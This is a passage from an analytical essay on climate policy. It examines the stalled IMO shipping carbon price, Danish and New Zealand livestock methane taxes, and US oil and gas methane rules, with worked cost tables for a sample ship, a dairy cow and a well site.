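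The synthetic quota in 2030 will test both versions. If governments keep the quota and suppliers either deliver fuel at about 12 times the normal price or pay billions in fines, aviation will be an exception. If the EU cuts the quota or waives the fines because no plants exist, the account's prediction will have been correct, even though the law seemed to contradict it in 2023. The first sign should come well before 2030, since a large plant without an investment decision by about 2027 is unlikely to be producing in time. Full results may take longer, because suppliers that miss the 2030–31 average have until the end of 2034 to make up the missing fuel.

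## Shipping: the stalled global carbon price

The UN's aviation agency opposed even the EU's narrower charge on flights, but the UN's shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), came close to adopting a worldwide carbon price. Clean fuel was as scarce for ships as for planes. In April 2025 IMO member states approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which would have made shipping the first industry to pay a global price on greenhouse gases. On 4 December 2026 they ended another round of talks without adopting it.

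### What one ship would pay

The framework limits a ship's fuel intensity, meaning its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used, counted from the extraction of the fuel to its use on board. It applies to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85 percent of the CO2 from international shipping, according to IMO (2025). DNV's *GHG Fuel Intensity (GFI)*, a guide by a ship classification society, gives the limits as percentages below the 2008 average of 93.3 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule. The lenient limit is 4 percent below that average in 2028 and 30 percent below it in 2035. The strict limit is 17 percent below it in 2028 and 43 percent below it in 2035.

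Between 2028 and 2030, a ship would pay $380 for each tonne it emits above the lenient limit and $100 for each tonne between the two limits. For a ship that exceeds both:

charge = energy used × [$380 × (ship's intensity − lenient limit) + $100 × (lenient limit − strict limit)]

Suppose a ship burns 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, which contain about 400 million megajoules. At an intensity of 92 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule, it emits 36,800 tonnes. The 2035 row assumes the first prices still apply, although governments have not yet set any beyond 2030.

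| Year | Lenient limit (g/MJ) | Strict limit (g/MJ) | Tonnes charged at $380 | Tonnes charged at $100 | Total charge | Average per tonne emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 89.6 | 77.4 | 973 | 4,852 | $0.85 million | $23 |
| 2030 | 85.8 | 73.7 | 2,466 | 4,852 | $1.42 million | $39 |
| 2035 | 65.3 | 53.2 | 10,676 | 4,852 | $4.54 million | $123 |

At October 2026 prices the ship's fuel costs about $9.1 million a year, so the charge would add 9 percent to the fuel bill in 2028 and 50 percent in 2035. Pacific island states wanted a flat levy on every tonne, and S&P Global reported that some countries pushed for $150 a tonne. That would have cost this ship $5.5 million a year from the start, more than six times the 2028 charge.

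A ship cleaner than the strict limit would earn surplus units. Its owner could keep them for up to two years or transfer them to a ship that would otherwise pay $380 a tonne, but could not use them to avoid the $100 charge. The charges would go into a fund that rewards ships using fuels with emissions of no more than 19 grams per megajoule. The fund would also pay for training and port infrastructure in developing countries and help vulnerable states such as small island nations. IMO says this is not a global carbon tax, because ships would pay only for emissions above the limits and national treasuries would receive nothing. It would be a restriction either way, since owners would have to cut emissions or pay.

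Owners could reduce their bills by blending in some biofuel. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) gives October prices in Singapore of $22.78 per gigajoule for fuel oil, $27 for a blend with 24 percent biofuel and $48.47 for sustainable methanol. If the biofuel emits 80 percent less than fuel oil, the blend costs about $240 per tonne of emissions avoided. Because that is between $100 and $380, the owner would blend just enough to reach the lenient limit and then pay $100 a tonne for the rest. This would reduce the example ship's cost in 2030 from about $1.42 million to about $1.08 million.

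Transport & Environment's *Impact of the IMOs draft Net Zero Framework* (2025) predicts the same behaviour. The campaign group argues that $380 a tonne would favour fairly affordable biofuels and do too little for fuels made from clean hydrogen, and that about $600 would be more useful. As with the EU's aviation mandate, the framework would at first mostly have expanded the market for the cheapest clean fuel, and the fund's rewards would have had to support the others.

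### From 63 votes in favour to no decision

In April 2025, countries voted 63 to 16 to approve a draft of the framework, which needed only a simple majority. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* counts 24 abstentions. The framework amends MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, so adopting it takes two-thirds of the votes cast by the 108 countries that have joined the convention's air pollution annex. Even after adoption, a third of those countries could block the amendment by objecting within a set period of at least ten months, and so could a smaller group whose registered ships make up half of the world's tonnage.

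The April majority was 80 percent of the yes and no votes, but it did not last until October, when the members met to adopt the framework. Singapore proposed delaying the decision for a year, and Saudi Arabia called a vote on the motion. According to Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework*, 57 delegations voted to delay, 49 voted against and 21 abstained. Postponement needed only a simple majority, so opponents could stop the framework without showing that a third of the members rejected it. The 49 that voted against delay would have fallen far short of the two-thirds needed for adoption if all the other delegations had voted no.

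In spring 2026 the responsible committee set up a working group to narrow the differences. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* reports that after the group's September meeting, observers thought at least two-thirds of the states supported a central system of charges and rewards. The November meeting ended without an agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) cites researchers at University College London, who found that most states that spoke still backed the 2025 design and that support was growing for letting shipowners pay directly into projects instead of the fund.

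The committee then met from 30 November to 4 December and did not reconvene the session that could have adopted the rules. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the committee approved a weaker outline as a basis for further talks. The outline replaces the two limits with a single limit that would split in two at an undecided later date, and it gives no figures for either. The price is also undecided, and the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΙΜΟ* (2026), relaying the trade paper Lloyd's List, says governments might drop it altogether.

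A new "invest" option, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would let companies invest in clean shipping projects and possibly earn a return, which could remove most of the burden. If the owner in the example owed $1.42 million in 2030 and invested it in a project that paid a normal commercial return, the charge would cost almost nothing. A delegate told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work."

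Talks resume in April 2027, with another important meeting in October, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*. The rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would first have to comply in 2030, two years later than planned.

### Expensive fuel or opposition from oil producers

Shipping gives some support to the view that restrictions wait for cheap substitutes. Sustainable methanol costs more than twice as much as fuel oil, and low-carbon fuels make up less than 1 percent of marine fuel, against an IMO target of at least 5 percent by 2030. Liberia has proposed linking the rules to the availability and affordability of cleaner fuels, which would make that link part of the treaty. The IMO has also agreed more easily on cheaper measures. Binding efficiency rules took effect in 2022, and owners can partly meet them by sailing more slowly,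 one of the cheaper ways to cut a ship's emissions.

Some developing countries feared that the charge would raise food prices. The United States and others argued that it could raise shipping costs by more than 10 percent, according to the UN news report *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved* (Mishra, 2025). If fuel accounts for half of a ship's costs, the example ship's total costs would rise by about 5 percent in 2028, 8 percent in 2030 and 25 percent in 2035. The estimate of more than 10 percent is therefore too high for the first years but possible later, though owners who switched fuels would pay less. These figures don't show how much food prices would rise, since freight is only part of what a shopper pays.

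But clean fuel was just as expensive in April 2025, when the framework passed easily. The food question was also open then, because the same meeting agreed to study it further. The price of methanol is very unlikely to explain why so many governments changed position within six months.

American pressure is a better explanation. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that the United States threatened tariffs and port taxes before the October vote. An AP story carried by WSOC-TV reports that it also threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee. *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern* (Schuler, 2025) says the threats were aimed especially at developing and climate-vulnerable states, and that many of their delegates called them bullying. The day before the vote, President Trump called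 the framework a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping". Nobody can say how many of the 57 votes for delay came from fear of the United States, and how many from doubts about food prices or who would receive the money.

The opponents' interests also make the cost of clean fuel a poor explanation for their opposition. The United States and Saudi Arabia are among the largest oil producers, and the framework was meant to reduce oil sales to ships. Cheap green methanol would lower the cost of the rule for shipowners and food importers, but it would threaten oil exporters more because ships would switch sooner. A cheap substitute could therefore win over the developing countries that hesitated while leaving the leading opponents as hostile as before. The United States has instead proposed a voluntary scheme, with no restrictions, that rewards ships for using alternative fuels, including liquefied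 natural gas, a fossil fuel.

These opponents had so much influence partly because of how the IMO makes decisions. Its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said in December that consensus among the members mattered more than a quick majority decision. This makes sense because the countries where ships are registered have to enforce the rules and can object after a vote. cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* quotes an observer from a German conservation group who counted among the opponents Panama and Liberia, which both register a large share of the world's merchant ships. But seeking consensus means that two-thirds support is not enough, and each attempt to win over the remaining states weakens the text.

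### The EU acted with the same fuels

In 2023 the EU, which did not need the IMO's consent, passed one law that brought shipping into its emissions trading system and another, FuelEU Maritime, on ships' use of renewable and low-carbon fuels. DNV compares the global framework's surplus units to FuelEU's pooling, in which cleaner ships make up for dirtier ones, and the payments into the IMO fund to FuelEU's penalty.

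Ships in Rotterdam and Singapore can choose from much the same fuels at almost the same cost, but only those in Rotterdam face binding rules. Most of that difference must therefore come from something other than the price of methanol. At €80 an allowance, a voyage whose owner must buy allowances for every tonne emitted would exceed the €60 threshold for a strict rule, although a ship can sometimes avoid part of the charge by calling at a port just outside the EU.

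The EU could also outvote governments with large shipping interests. In October 2025, Cyprus, Greece and Malta threatened to break with the common EU position at the IMO by abstaining or voting against the framework. EU laws of this kind do not need unanimity, so the three governments could not stop one, but at the IMO they could have joined a blocking minority.

I take the European rules as evidence that a group of willing governments can restrict a sector before it has a cheap substitute, as long as they control something the industry needs, in this case access to their ports. But the EU is rich and imports most of its oil. Governments that sell oil or worry about the price of imported grain have less reason to copy it, so the case does not show that every state could do the same.

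### Why shipowners want a global rule

Many of the companies that would pay the charge supported it. In August 2024 the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), the industry's main trade body, joined Liberia and the Bahamas in proposing a fuel standard combined with a price on emissions (Bahamas, Liberia and ICS, *Revised draft amendments to MARPOL Annex VI*, 2024). By October 2025 Liberia opposed the framework. The ICS said it was disappointed by the delay and repeated this in December 2026.

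Shipping companies have several reasons to want such a rule. A worldwide charge raises every competitor's costs together, so they can pass more of it on to their customers. According to Schuler, container lines have also invested $150 billion in ships designed to run on green fuels, and these ships would be worth more if rivals had to pay for burning oil. This is an example of the "green spiral" in an industry where clean fuel is still expensive. Owners ordering a ship that will last about 25 years also want to know which fuel to plan for.

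However, the ICS's secretary general, Thomas Kazakos, says the IMO's measure must replace unilateral carbon pricing so that ships do not pay twice for the same emissions, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). German shipowners have similar concerns and complain that the European rules distort competition.

At first, a global rule would cost less than the one it replaced on some European routes. Burning a tonne of fuel oil releases about 3.1 tonnes of CO2, so on a voyage where the owner must buy every allowance, the EU charge is about €250 per tonne of fuel. The framework would have charged the example ship about $85 per tonne of fuel in 2028. If the first prices had stayed in place, it would have charged $454 by 2035, more than the European rule. The December outline leaves those later limits and prices open, and the ICS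 has asked only for a framework that is "fit for purpose". The ICS's support is good evidence that shipowners prefer one rule to many, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a strict one.

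## Livestock methane: exemptions and attempts at pricing

Few governments have tried to charge farmers for methane. New Zealand planned a price and then dropped it, while Denmark has agreed to tax livestock emissions from 2030. Neither country could offer farmers a cheap way to eliminate the methane while keeping the same herds, so the price of a substitute cannot fully explain why their policies differ.

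### What can cut methane now

Livestock farms release methane from the belching of cattle and sheep and from stored manure, including pig manure. Cattle and sheep digestion produces more than 40 percent of New Zealand's greenhouse gas emissions, according to Business Standard's *New Zealand emerging as global laboratory for climate-friendly cows*, a Bloomberg report from July 2026. The Copenhagen Post's *Danish government strikes major green deal* (2024) reports that Danish farm emissions had not fallen for more than ten years. Farming's share of Danish emissions could reach 46 percent by 2030 as other sectors cut their emissions, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Δανία θεσπίζει τον πρώτο ευρωπαϊκό φόρο άνθρακα στη γεωργία*.

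Feed additives are the most developed remedy, but the animal has to keep eating them. In published trials, the most studied additive, 3-nitrooxypropanol, has typically cut the methane dairy cows belch by about 30 percent.

The Danish economics ministry's *Klimaløsning for landbruget mv* (Økonomiministeriet, 2024) assumes that the planned livestock tax will exceed the cost of additives after 2031. The tax would be 390 kroner per tonne of CO2 equivalent in 2031 and 480 in 2032, so the ministry must expect additives to cost between the two, or about €52 to €64 per tonne. That is less than the price of an EU allowance and far less than the cost of cutting aviation emissions. But an additive that leaves 70 percent of the methane is only a partial remedy, like replacing coal with gas.

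Additives also suit Danish dairy cows, which farmers feed in barns, better than New Zealand's herds, which graze outdoors. New Zealand companies are therefore working on longer-lasting treatments. Ruminant BioTech, based in Auckland, makes a capsule that sits in the animal's stomach and slowly releases a methane-suppressing compound. The widely quoted figure for its cut in emissions per animal, "as much as 70 per cent", is a maximum, and Bloomberg attributes it only to "research". It is safer to treat the figure as a company claim until independent trials report an average for grazing herds. The capsule was still awaiting registration in July 2026.

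Other products are further from the market. Researchers are testing probiotics, vaccines and compounds from daffodils. A vaccine from the American company ArkeaBio is in a trial at Texas A&M University. The state-owned farming company Pamu is breeding cattle that emit less. Its animals spend eight weeks at a time in a barn where staff measure their methane. Breeding is slow, but each generation keeps the gains of the last, and farmers avoid the yearly cost of a vaccine or additive.

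Keeping fewer animals requires no new technology. Økonomiministeriet's *Effektvurderinger af klimaløsning for landbruget mv* (2024) forecasts that Denmark's climate package will reduce cattle output by 5.2 percent in 2030 and 9.3 percent in 2035. The climate benefit is smaller if farmers abroad raise more cattle to fill the gap.

### Exemptions written into law

The US Congress has explicitly protected livestock, using a clause in federal spending bills to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from requiring permits for the greenhouse gases that livestock release. The clause does not depend on the cost of cutting emissions, so it would remain until Congress dropped it, even if a methane-reducing capsule were free.

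The EU's industrial emissions directive, which requires large industrial sites to hold pollution permits, covers some pig and poultry farms. Agrozona's *Земеделската комисия на ЕП* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Parliament's agriculture committee backed a return to the directive's original thresholds of 40,000 poultry, 2,000 pigs or 750 sows. That list omits cattle, which belch far more methane than pigs or poultry. Parliament's environment committee will consider the opinion next.

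The farm lobbies Copa and Cogeca argue that the current rules would burden family farms with paperwork and investment, and would shift consumption towards imports. Cheaper methane treatments would weaken the investment argument but not the paperwork one. So in both the US and the EU, some resistance would remain even if treatments became cheap.

### New Zealand: public money instead of a price

New Zealand tried to price farm emissions before Denmark did. An early proposal for a levy failed, and the government later worked through He Waka Eke Noa, a partnership with the farm sector, to seek a scheme that farmers would accept. It announced a plan in 2022 but withdrew it after widespread protests by farmers, according to newmobility.news' *World’s first* (2024). Finansavisen's *Danmark* (2024) reported that the plan had been abandoned by the time Denmark reached its own deal in June 2024. The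 agricultural research network CGIAR attributes the plan's failure to both the farmers' opposition and a change of government.

The new centre-right government then weakened the target itself. In 2025 it set a goal of cutting methane by 14 to 24 percent from 2017 levels by 2050, instead of 24 to 47 percent. It based the change on the idea of "no additional warming". Methane breaks down within a couple of decades, so a slight decline in emissions is enough to stop it from adding to warming. Farmers welcomed the approach, but scientists criticised it because it accepts the warming that the herds already cause.

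The new target would be easy to meet if the capsule worked as advertised. Ignoring manure and changes in herd size, cutting emissions by 70 percent in a third of the animals would reduce methane by 23 percent, and doing so in two-thirds of the animals would reach the top of the old range. If the capsule cut emissions by 30 percent, farmers would have to treat about four-fifths of the animals to reach 24 percent.

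New Zealand now uses public money to encourage some of the methane cuts that a price would have encouraged. AgriZeroNZ, a partnership founded in 2023, has NZ$191 million to invest in methane-cutting technology, half from the government and half from ten industry partners. It has committed around NZ$80 million, including NZ$5.8 million to Ruminant BioTech. In June 2026 the government announced another NZ$51 million over three years to help farmers adopt the new tools, which private partners will match.

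This order of events fits poorly with the view that restrictions follow cheap substitutes. The government loosened its target as the first products approached the market, when that view predicts a price should have been getting easier to impose. Advocates of sequencing could reply that the government is paying for the tools first and can charge farmers later. But Prime Minister Christopher Luxon has said of the government's plans that "we ain't shutting down any farms", and a weaker target removes much of the reason to charge farmers.

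Farmers do face some pressure from customers. Mars and Nestlé will pay more for lower-emission dairy products, and New Zealand's trade agreements with the UK and the EU require efforts to cut emissions. AgriZeroNZ's chief executive, Wayne McNee, warns that exporters could lose access to some markets if they do nothing.

### What one Danish cow would cost

Denmark negotiated its tax on livestock emissions in talks called the Green Tripartite. On 24 June 2024 the government reached agreement with the main farm lobby, a conservation group, two trade unions, the industry federation and the association of municipalities (Regeringen, *Aftale om et Grønt Danmark*, 2024). The tax would start at 300 kroner per tonne of CO2 equivalent in 2030 and rise to 750 in 2035, in 2022 prices.

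Farmers would pay much less than those rates on average. The Danish tax ministry's factsheet, Skatteministeriet's *Faktaark*, sets a deduction worth 60 percent of the average emissions for each type of animal. The tax on one animal is therefore:

tax = rate × (the animal's emissions − 0.6 × average emissions for its type)

Suppose an average dairy cow causes 6 tonnes of emissions a year, 4 from belching and 2 from manure. The deduction covers 3.6 tonnes, so the farmer pays tax on 2.4. A feed additive that cut the belched methane by 30 percent would lower emissions by 1.2 tonnes and halve the tax.

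| Year | Rate per tonne | Tax without the deduction | Tax on an average cow | Tax on a cow given the additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 300 kroner | 1,800 kroner | 720 kroner (€97) | 360 kroner |
| 2032 | 480 kroner | 2,880 kroner | 1,152 kroner (€154) | 576 kroner |
| 2035 | 750 kroner | 4,500 kroner | 1,800 kroner (€241) | 900 kroner |

Under Denmark's carbon tax on livestock, a farmer with 200 cows would owe 144,000 kroner, or about €19,000, in 2030 and two and a half times as much in 2035. The 2030 charge works out to 720 kroner per cow, close to the €100 reported in Stone's *Denmark to charge farmers €100 per cow in 'world first' carbon tax*.

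The deduction works much like the free allowances for steel and cement. It lowers the average price to 120 kroner a tonne in 2030 and 300 in 2035, but a farmer who cuts a cow's emissions still saves the full rate on each tonne avoided. A farmer who sells the cow also loses its deduction, so the incentive to keep a smaller herd is only 40 percent as strong.

That choice makes sense only if farmers have a way to cut their cows' emissions. The ministry's figures imply that the additive would cost 468 to 576 kroner per cow and save 360 kroner of tax in 2030, so a farmer would lose money by using it. The state may subsidise the part of the cost that exceeds the tax rate. If the additives cut emissions by 0.4 million tonnes in 2030, as the ministry hopes, the subsidy would total 36 to 72 million kroner. By 2032 the tax alone should make the additive worth buying.

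The ministry expects the tax to cut emissions by 0.4 million tonnes in 2030, out of 1.8 million for the whole package, and by 1.3 out of 3.3 million in 2035. Most of the other cuts come from subsidies, rules on fertiliser, new forest and the flooding of carbon-rich farmland. The think tank CONCITO, which advised the negotiators, argues in *Green deal has several good elements, but creates uncertainty about sufficient reductions* that the agreement leaves it unclear whether farm emissions will fall enough.

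### Is the tax law yet?

In November 2024, seven Danish parties signed a framework agreement, Regeringen's *Aftale om Implementering af et Grønt Danmark* (2024), in which they promised to vote for the laws needed to carry out the deal. CGIAR writes that Denmark adopted the tax that month, but the agreement alone cannot make farmers pay it. If the planned cuts do not materialise, the parties must find up to 2.2 million tonnes of replacement cuts in farming, so they could not shift the burden to other sectors.

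In March 2026, El Español's *Dinamarca cambia las normas* reported that parliament still had to approve the tax. By then, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen had called an election for 24 March, so every bill not yet passed lapsed (Christensen 2026, *Folketingsvalg betyder, at fremsatte lovforslag bortfalder*).

The Social Democrats, the Socialist People's Party, the Moderates and the Social Liberals formed a coalition and presented their programme on 2 June (Cakirtekin, 2026, *Denmark's new coalition government unveils agenda centered on taxes, welfare*). The programme says Denmark will introduce a CO2 tax on livestock production and keep up the pace of the tripartite agreement (Regeringen, 2026). It is not a statute, although Agrodigital's *Gobierno de Dinamarca* (2026) describes it as definitively establishing the tax. In August, FarmingUK's *UK pork market exposed as Denmark plans major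 pig sector reforms* still listed the tax among the proposed reforms.

Danish livestock still scores zero under the scoring rule. If parliament passes the agreed rates, the average price would be about €16 a tonne in 2030, which scores 1, and about €40 in 2035, which scores 2. Livestock would be partly restricted by 2035, and more so than EU industry was in 2023.

The seven parties to the deal have already postponed one related measure, a tax on the lime that farmers spread on fields, in December 2025 (Skatteministeriet, *Beslutningspapir vedr. afgift på urenset spildevand fra overløb*, 2025). A food industry group, Fødevarealliancen, wants the government to pause the whole agreement, and the opposition party Danmarksdemokraterne (2025) rejects the livestock tax because of the jobs that would be lost. The ministry estimates that regulating farm emissions will reduce farm employment by about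 1,500 jobs in 2030 and 1,950 in 2035. The government will review the rates and the deduction in 2032, before most of the increase in the tax takes effect.

### Why Denmark went further

The deduction and the use of the revenue explain much of the farm lobby's consent. The Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *The Danish government and parties in “Green Tripartite” agree on a ground-breaking* says the proceeds from 2030 and 2031 will go back to the industry to pay for its transition. A fund of about 40 billion kroner will also pay landowners to plant forest, restore wetlands or give up farmland. Consumers would barely notice the tax, since the economics ministry expects it to add 0.1 kroner to a 13-kroner litre of milk in 2030. Germany also used payments to win consent for its coal exit, but spent much more.

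Generosity alone does not explain Denmark's tax, because New Zealand also offered farmers money. *Agreement on a Green Denmark* (Lange and Gran, 2025) traces the tax to the political agreement of December 2019 on a climate act, which set a binding target of cutting national emissions by 70 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. Farming was on course to produce almost half of the remaining emissions, so other industries would have had to make the cuts that farmers avoided. The industry federation and the metalworkers' union therefore had reason to want farmers to contribute, and both took part in the negotiations. New Zealand's government instead lowered its methane target to accommodate farmers.

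Exports are a less convincing explanation, because Denmark exports around 85 percent of its pork and its pig farmers also face foreign competitors who pay no tax. The two countries probably differ because New Zealand's economy depends more on farming. Agriculture is central to its exports, and Luxon treats it as the main source of growth, while Denmark has other large industries whose employers and unions can push back.

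The Danish deal also included the farm lobby and parties of the left and right, so it survived a change of government in 2026, whereas a change of government had helped end New Zealand's plan. CGIAR credits the three-way bargaining for the lack of major nationwide protests. These explanations are hard to separate with only two countries. The cost of cutting methane still played some role, because Danish farmers could expect to use an affordable additive in their barns and New Zealand's could not.

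Cost explains even less about Denmark's latest restriction on farmers. The new government has decided to ban new pig farms and the expansion of existing ones for a year while it prepares stricter rules, according to Super Express' *Dania zakazuje budowy nowych ferm świń*. Organic farms and those with outdoor access are exempt. The farm lobby calls the ban illegal and may go to court. Pig farming was a major issue in the March election, mainly because of its effects on animals, the environment and people living nearby. The ban was not prompted by a cheap new way of raising pigs, but it lets existing farms keep operating, much as Britain's 2009 rule on new coal plants spared the old ones.

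## Oil and gas methane: cheap to cut, still resisted

Oil and gas companies could capture and sell much of the methane they lose, because it is the main ingredient of natural gas, whereas farmers cannot sell the methane that their cattle belch. Yet a cheap remedy has not been enough to bring about lasting strict rules. Within about a decade, the US government has adopted, repealed, restored, tightened and begun to loosen methane rules for the industry.

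### How the gas escapes

Oil and gas operations released about 81 million tonnes of methane in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2026*. About 80 percent came from upstream operations (wells, the small pipelines that gather their output, and processing plants).

Some methane leaks through worn valves and seals. Companies also release some on purpose, which is called venting. Storage tanks let off vapour by design, and crews vent the gas from a pipeline before they repair it. Many well sites have no electricity, so their valves and pumps run on gas pressure and release a little gas each time they move. Companies also burn off, or flare, gas they cannot or do not want to sell, usually gas that came up with oil. Flaring turns most of the methane into carbon dioxide, but a flare that burns badly lets some through, and one that goes out releases all of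 it.

Oil and gas companies can cut methane emissions with ordinary engineering. Crews find leaks with infrared cameras and repair them, replace gas-driven valves with electric ones, and fit tanks with compressors that send the vapour into the pipeline. Companies can also sell the gas that comes up with oil or burn it in a small generator on site.

### When the captured gas pays for the repair

The cost of a repair depends on how much gas it saves and what that gas is worth:

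net cost per tonne of methane = (annual cost of the equipment ÷ tonnes saved a year) − value of a tonne of gas

A tonne of methane contains about 52 million British thermal units (MMBtu), the unit American companies use to price gas. It is worth $156 at $3 per MMBtu and $520 at $10. Suppose electric valves cost a site $3,000 a year, including equipment repayments.

| Site | Methane saved a year | Gas price per MMBtu | Value of the gas | Company's gain or loss | Cost per tonne of CO2 equivalent |
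|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy site, expensive gas | 10 tonnes | $10 | $5,200 | +$2,200 | −$7 |
| Busy site, cheap gas | 10 tonnes | $3 | $1,560 | −$1,440 | $5 |
| Small site, cheap gas | 2 tonnes | $3 | $312 | −$2,688 | $45 |

The busy site breaks even at a gas price of about $5.80 per MMBtu. The small site needs the same equipment but saves only a fifth as much gas. Even there, avoiding a tonne of CO2 equivalent costs less than an EU allowance, so the valves are a cheap way to limit warming but a bad investment for the company.

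The IEA estimates that, at 2025 energy prices, fossil fuel producers could have avoided more than 35 million of the 124 million tonnes of methane they emitted that year at no net cost. Upstream oil and gas accounted for nearly 30 million of those avoidable tonnes, close to half of the methane those operations emitted. Gas prices have risen since the conflict in the Middle East began, which makes more repairs profitable.

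In the Middle East and North Africa, about 60 percent of the methane cuts that existing technology allows would pay for themselves, but in North America less than 15 percent would, because gas is cheap there. Existing technology could cut North American methane emissions by 75 percent, so companies there could avoid at most about 11 percent of their emissions at no net cost.

### Why profitable repairs go undone

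The captured gas also needs a route to a buyer. Iran, Iraq and Algeria produce about 10 percent of the world's oil but account for 40 percent of flaring. Many of their flares burn within 20 kilometres of a pipeline, but Iraq lacks the infrastructure to use the gas, and sanctions limit the equipment Iran can buy.

Methane from small wells is harder to cut. "Marginal" wells in the United States produce less than 15 barrels of oil equivalent a day. They make up about 80 percent of the country's active wells but less than 10 percent of output. The IEA estimates that they emit 1 to 4 million tonnes of methane a year, up to a third of the total from onshore US production. Large companies often sell these wells to small operators who may not have the money to replace old equipment. Some operators keep a well barely running for years to put off the cost of plugging it.

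Pipeline companies have little stake in lost gas because they usually carry gas that belongs to someone else and can often pass the cost of losses on to their customers. Even a producer that owns its gas may have a better use for its money. A repair that returns 10 percent a year is profitable, but a company that can earn 30 percent on a new well will drill first.

Finding the leaks costs money too. In one study cited by the IEA, researchers detected no emissions at 55 to 60 percent of the production sites they visited, while the top 10 percent of sources released about 90 percent of the methane. A company therefore has to inspect many clean sites to find the few repairs that pay well.

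### American rules since 2016

In 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Obama set the first federal limits on methane from new oil and gas equipment. The Trump administration repealed them in 2020. In 2021 Congress restored the limits by cancelling the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it strike down recent regulations by simple majority. In March 2024 the Biden administration's EPA tightened the limits and told states to regulate existing equipment as well.

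Meanwhile, Congress had passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which set a charge on large emitters of $900 for each tonne of methane above a limit in 2024, rising to $1,500 in 2026, or about $30 to $50 per tonne of CO2 equivalent. For a company above the limit, the valves at the busy site would have been worth buying even when gas was cheap, since they cost $144 per tonne of methane avoided.

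No company will pay the methane charge for years, if ever. In early 2025 Congress cancelled the regulation that put the charge into effect, and in July it passed a bill postponing the charge itself until 2034. The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, had hoped for "permanent repeal of the punitive 'methane fee'". The charge is still in the statute because, like fuel taxes, it raises money. *How the Oil Industry Is Pushing EPA to 'Effectively Gut' Methane Rules* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that Republicans needed the revenue to pay for the tax cuts in the July bill.

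Then, in July 2025, the EPA postponed several deadlines in its own rules, many of them to January 2027. It confirmed the delay that December (EPA, 2025). Environmental groups sued, and the judges who heard the case on 14 October 2026 were sceptical of the agency's reasons. Duane Morris' *EPA's Second Round Of Methane Rollbacks* (2026), a law firm's advice to operators, warns that the original deadlines could return with little notice if the EPA loses.

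In April 2026 the agency gave companies more room to flare gas temporarily and eased the monitoring of gas sent to flares. That monitoring matters because gas with low energy content burns badly. The Biden administration had already agreed to reconsider both points after the industry petitioned, so this step was not purely partisan. But the final rule is weaker than the version first proposed, according to Harvard's environmental law programme (Harvard EELP, 2026).

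The proposal that the EPA published on 29 October 2026 goes much further. The National Law Review (2026) sets out the main changes:

| Subject | 2024 rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Very large leaks | Certified outsiders may report leaks of at least 100 kg an hour, and the operator must investigate | No such programme |
| Small wells, or all conventional wells | Instrument surveys for leaks at many sites | Quarterly checks by sight, sound and smell |
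| Gas that comes up with oil | Operators must generally send it to a sales line | Operators may burn it in flares that destroy 95 percent |
| Leaks from covers and vents | Any detected emission is an immediate violation | Operators generally have 24 hours to repair before a design violation |

Flaring harms the climate less than venting but still adds to warming. A flare that destroys 95 percent of the methane sent to it releases about 2.6 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of methane, plus unburned methane equivalent to another 1.5 tonnes. Venting the same tonne would be equivalent to about 30 tonnes of CO2. Selling the gas would release about as much CO2 as flaring it once the customer burned it, but the gas could replace other fuel.

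The public can comment until 16 December 2026, and the 2024 rule remains law in the meantime. The EPA is revising the methane rules rather than repealing them, even though it has proposed to find that it cannot regulate greenhouse gases from power plants under the same section of the Clean Air Act. According to The National Law Review (2026), the EPA says the methane rules have "their own regulatory history", and it may return to the question later.

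### Where the $45 billion comes from

EPA's *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2026) puts the savings from the proposal at $45 billion. That seems hard to reconcile with repairs that pay for themselves. The price of American gas is part of the explanation. EPA (2025) estimated that its delay of the rules for existing equipment would save companies $750 million in compliance costs and lose them $170 million in gas sales. The gas would have repaid about 23 cents of each dollar spent, which fits the IEA's low figure for North America. The rule also requires spending that recovers no gas, such as monitoring flares and keeping records.

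Cheap gas cannot explain the whole $45 billion, though. A year earlier, EPA (2025) estimated that the entire 2024 rule would cost $18 billion over 15 years, or $1.5 billion a year. At that rate, repealing the whole rule would save about $36 billion between 2027 and 2050, the period the new estimate covers, but the proposal only loosens it. The agency must have raised its cost assumptions or counted other benefits. It expects the changes to bring an extra 210 million barrels of oil and 1.41 trillion cubic feet of gas to market, worth about $19 billion at $70 a barrel and $3 per thousand cubic feet. If the $45 billion includes that output, it does not mainly measure what companies spend on methane. The extra oil comes to about 24,000 barrels a day, less than 0.2 percent of US production.

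None of these figures includes the value of the warming avoided. In 2024 the EPA projected that its rule would avoid the equivalent of 1.5 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2038. At a cost of $18 billion, that is roughly $12 a tonne, a small fraction of the cost of cutting emissions with aviation biofuel. Both sides can therefore be right about their own numbers, since the rule costs American companies money but is also one of the cheapest climate rules available.

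### Which companies wanted rules

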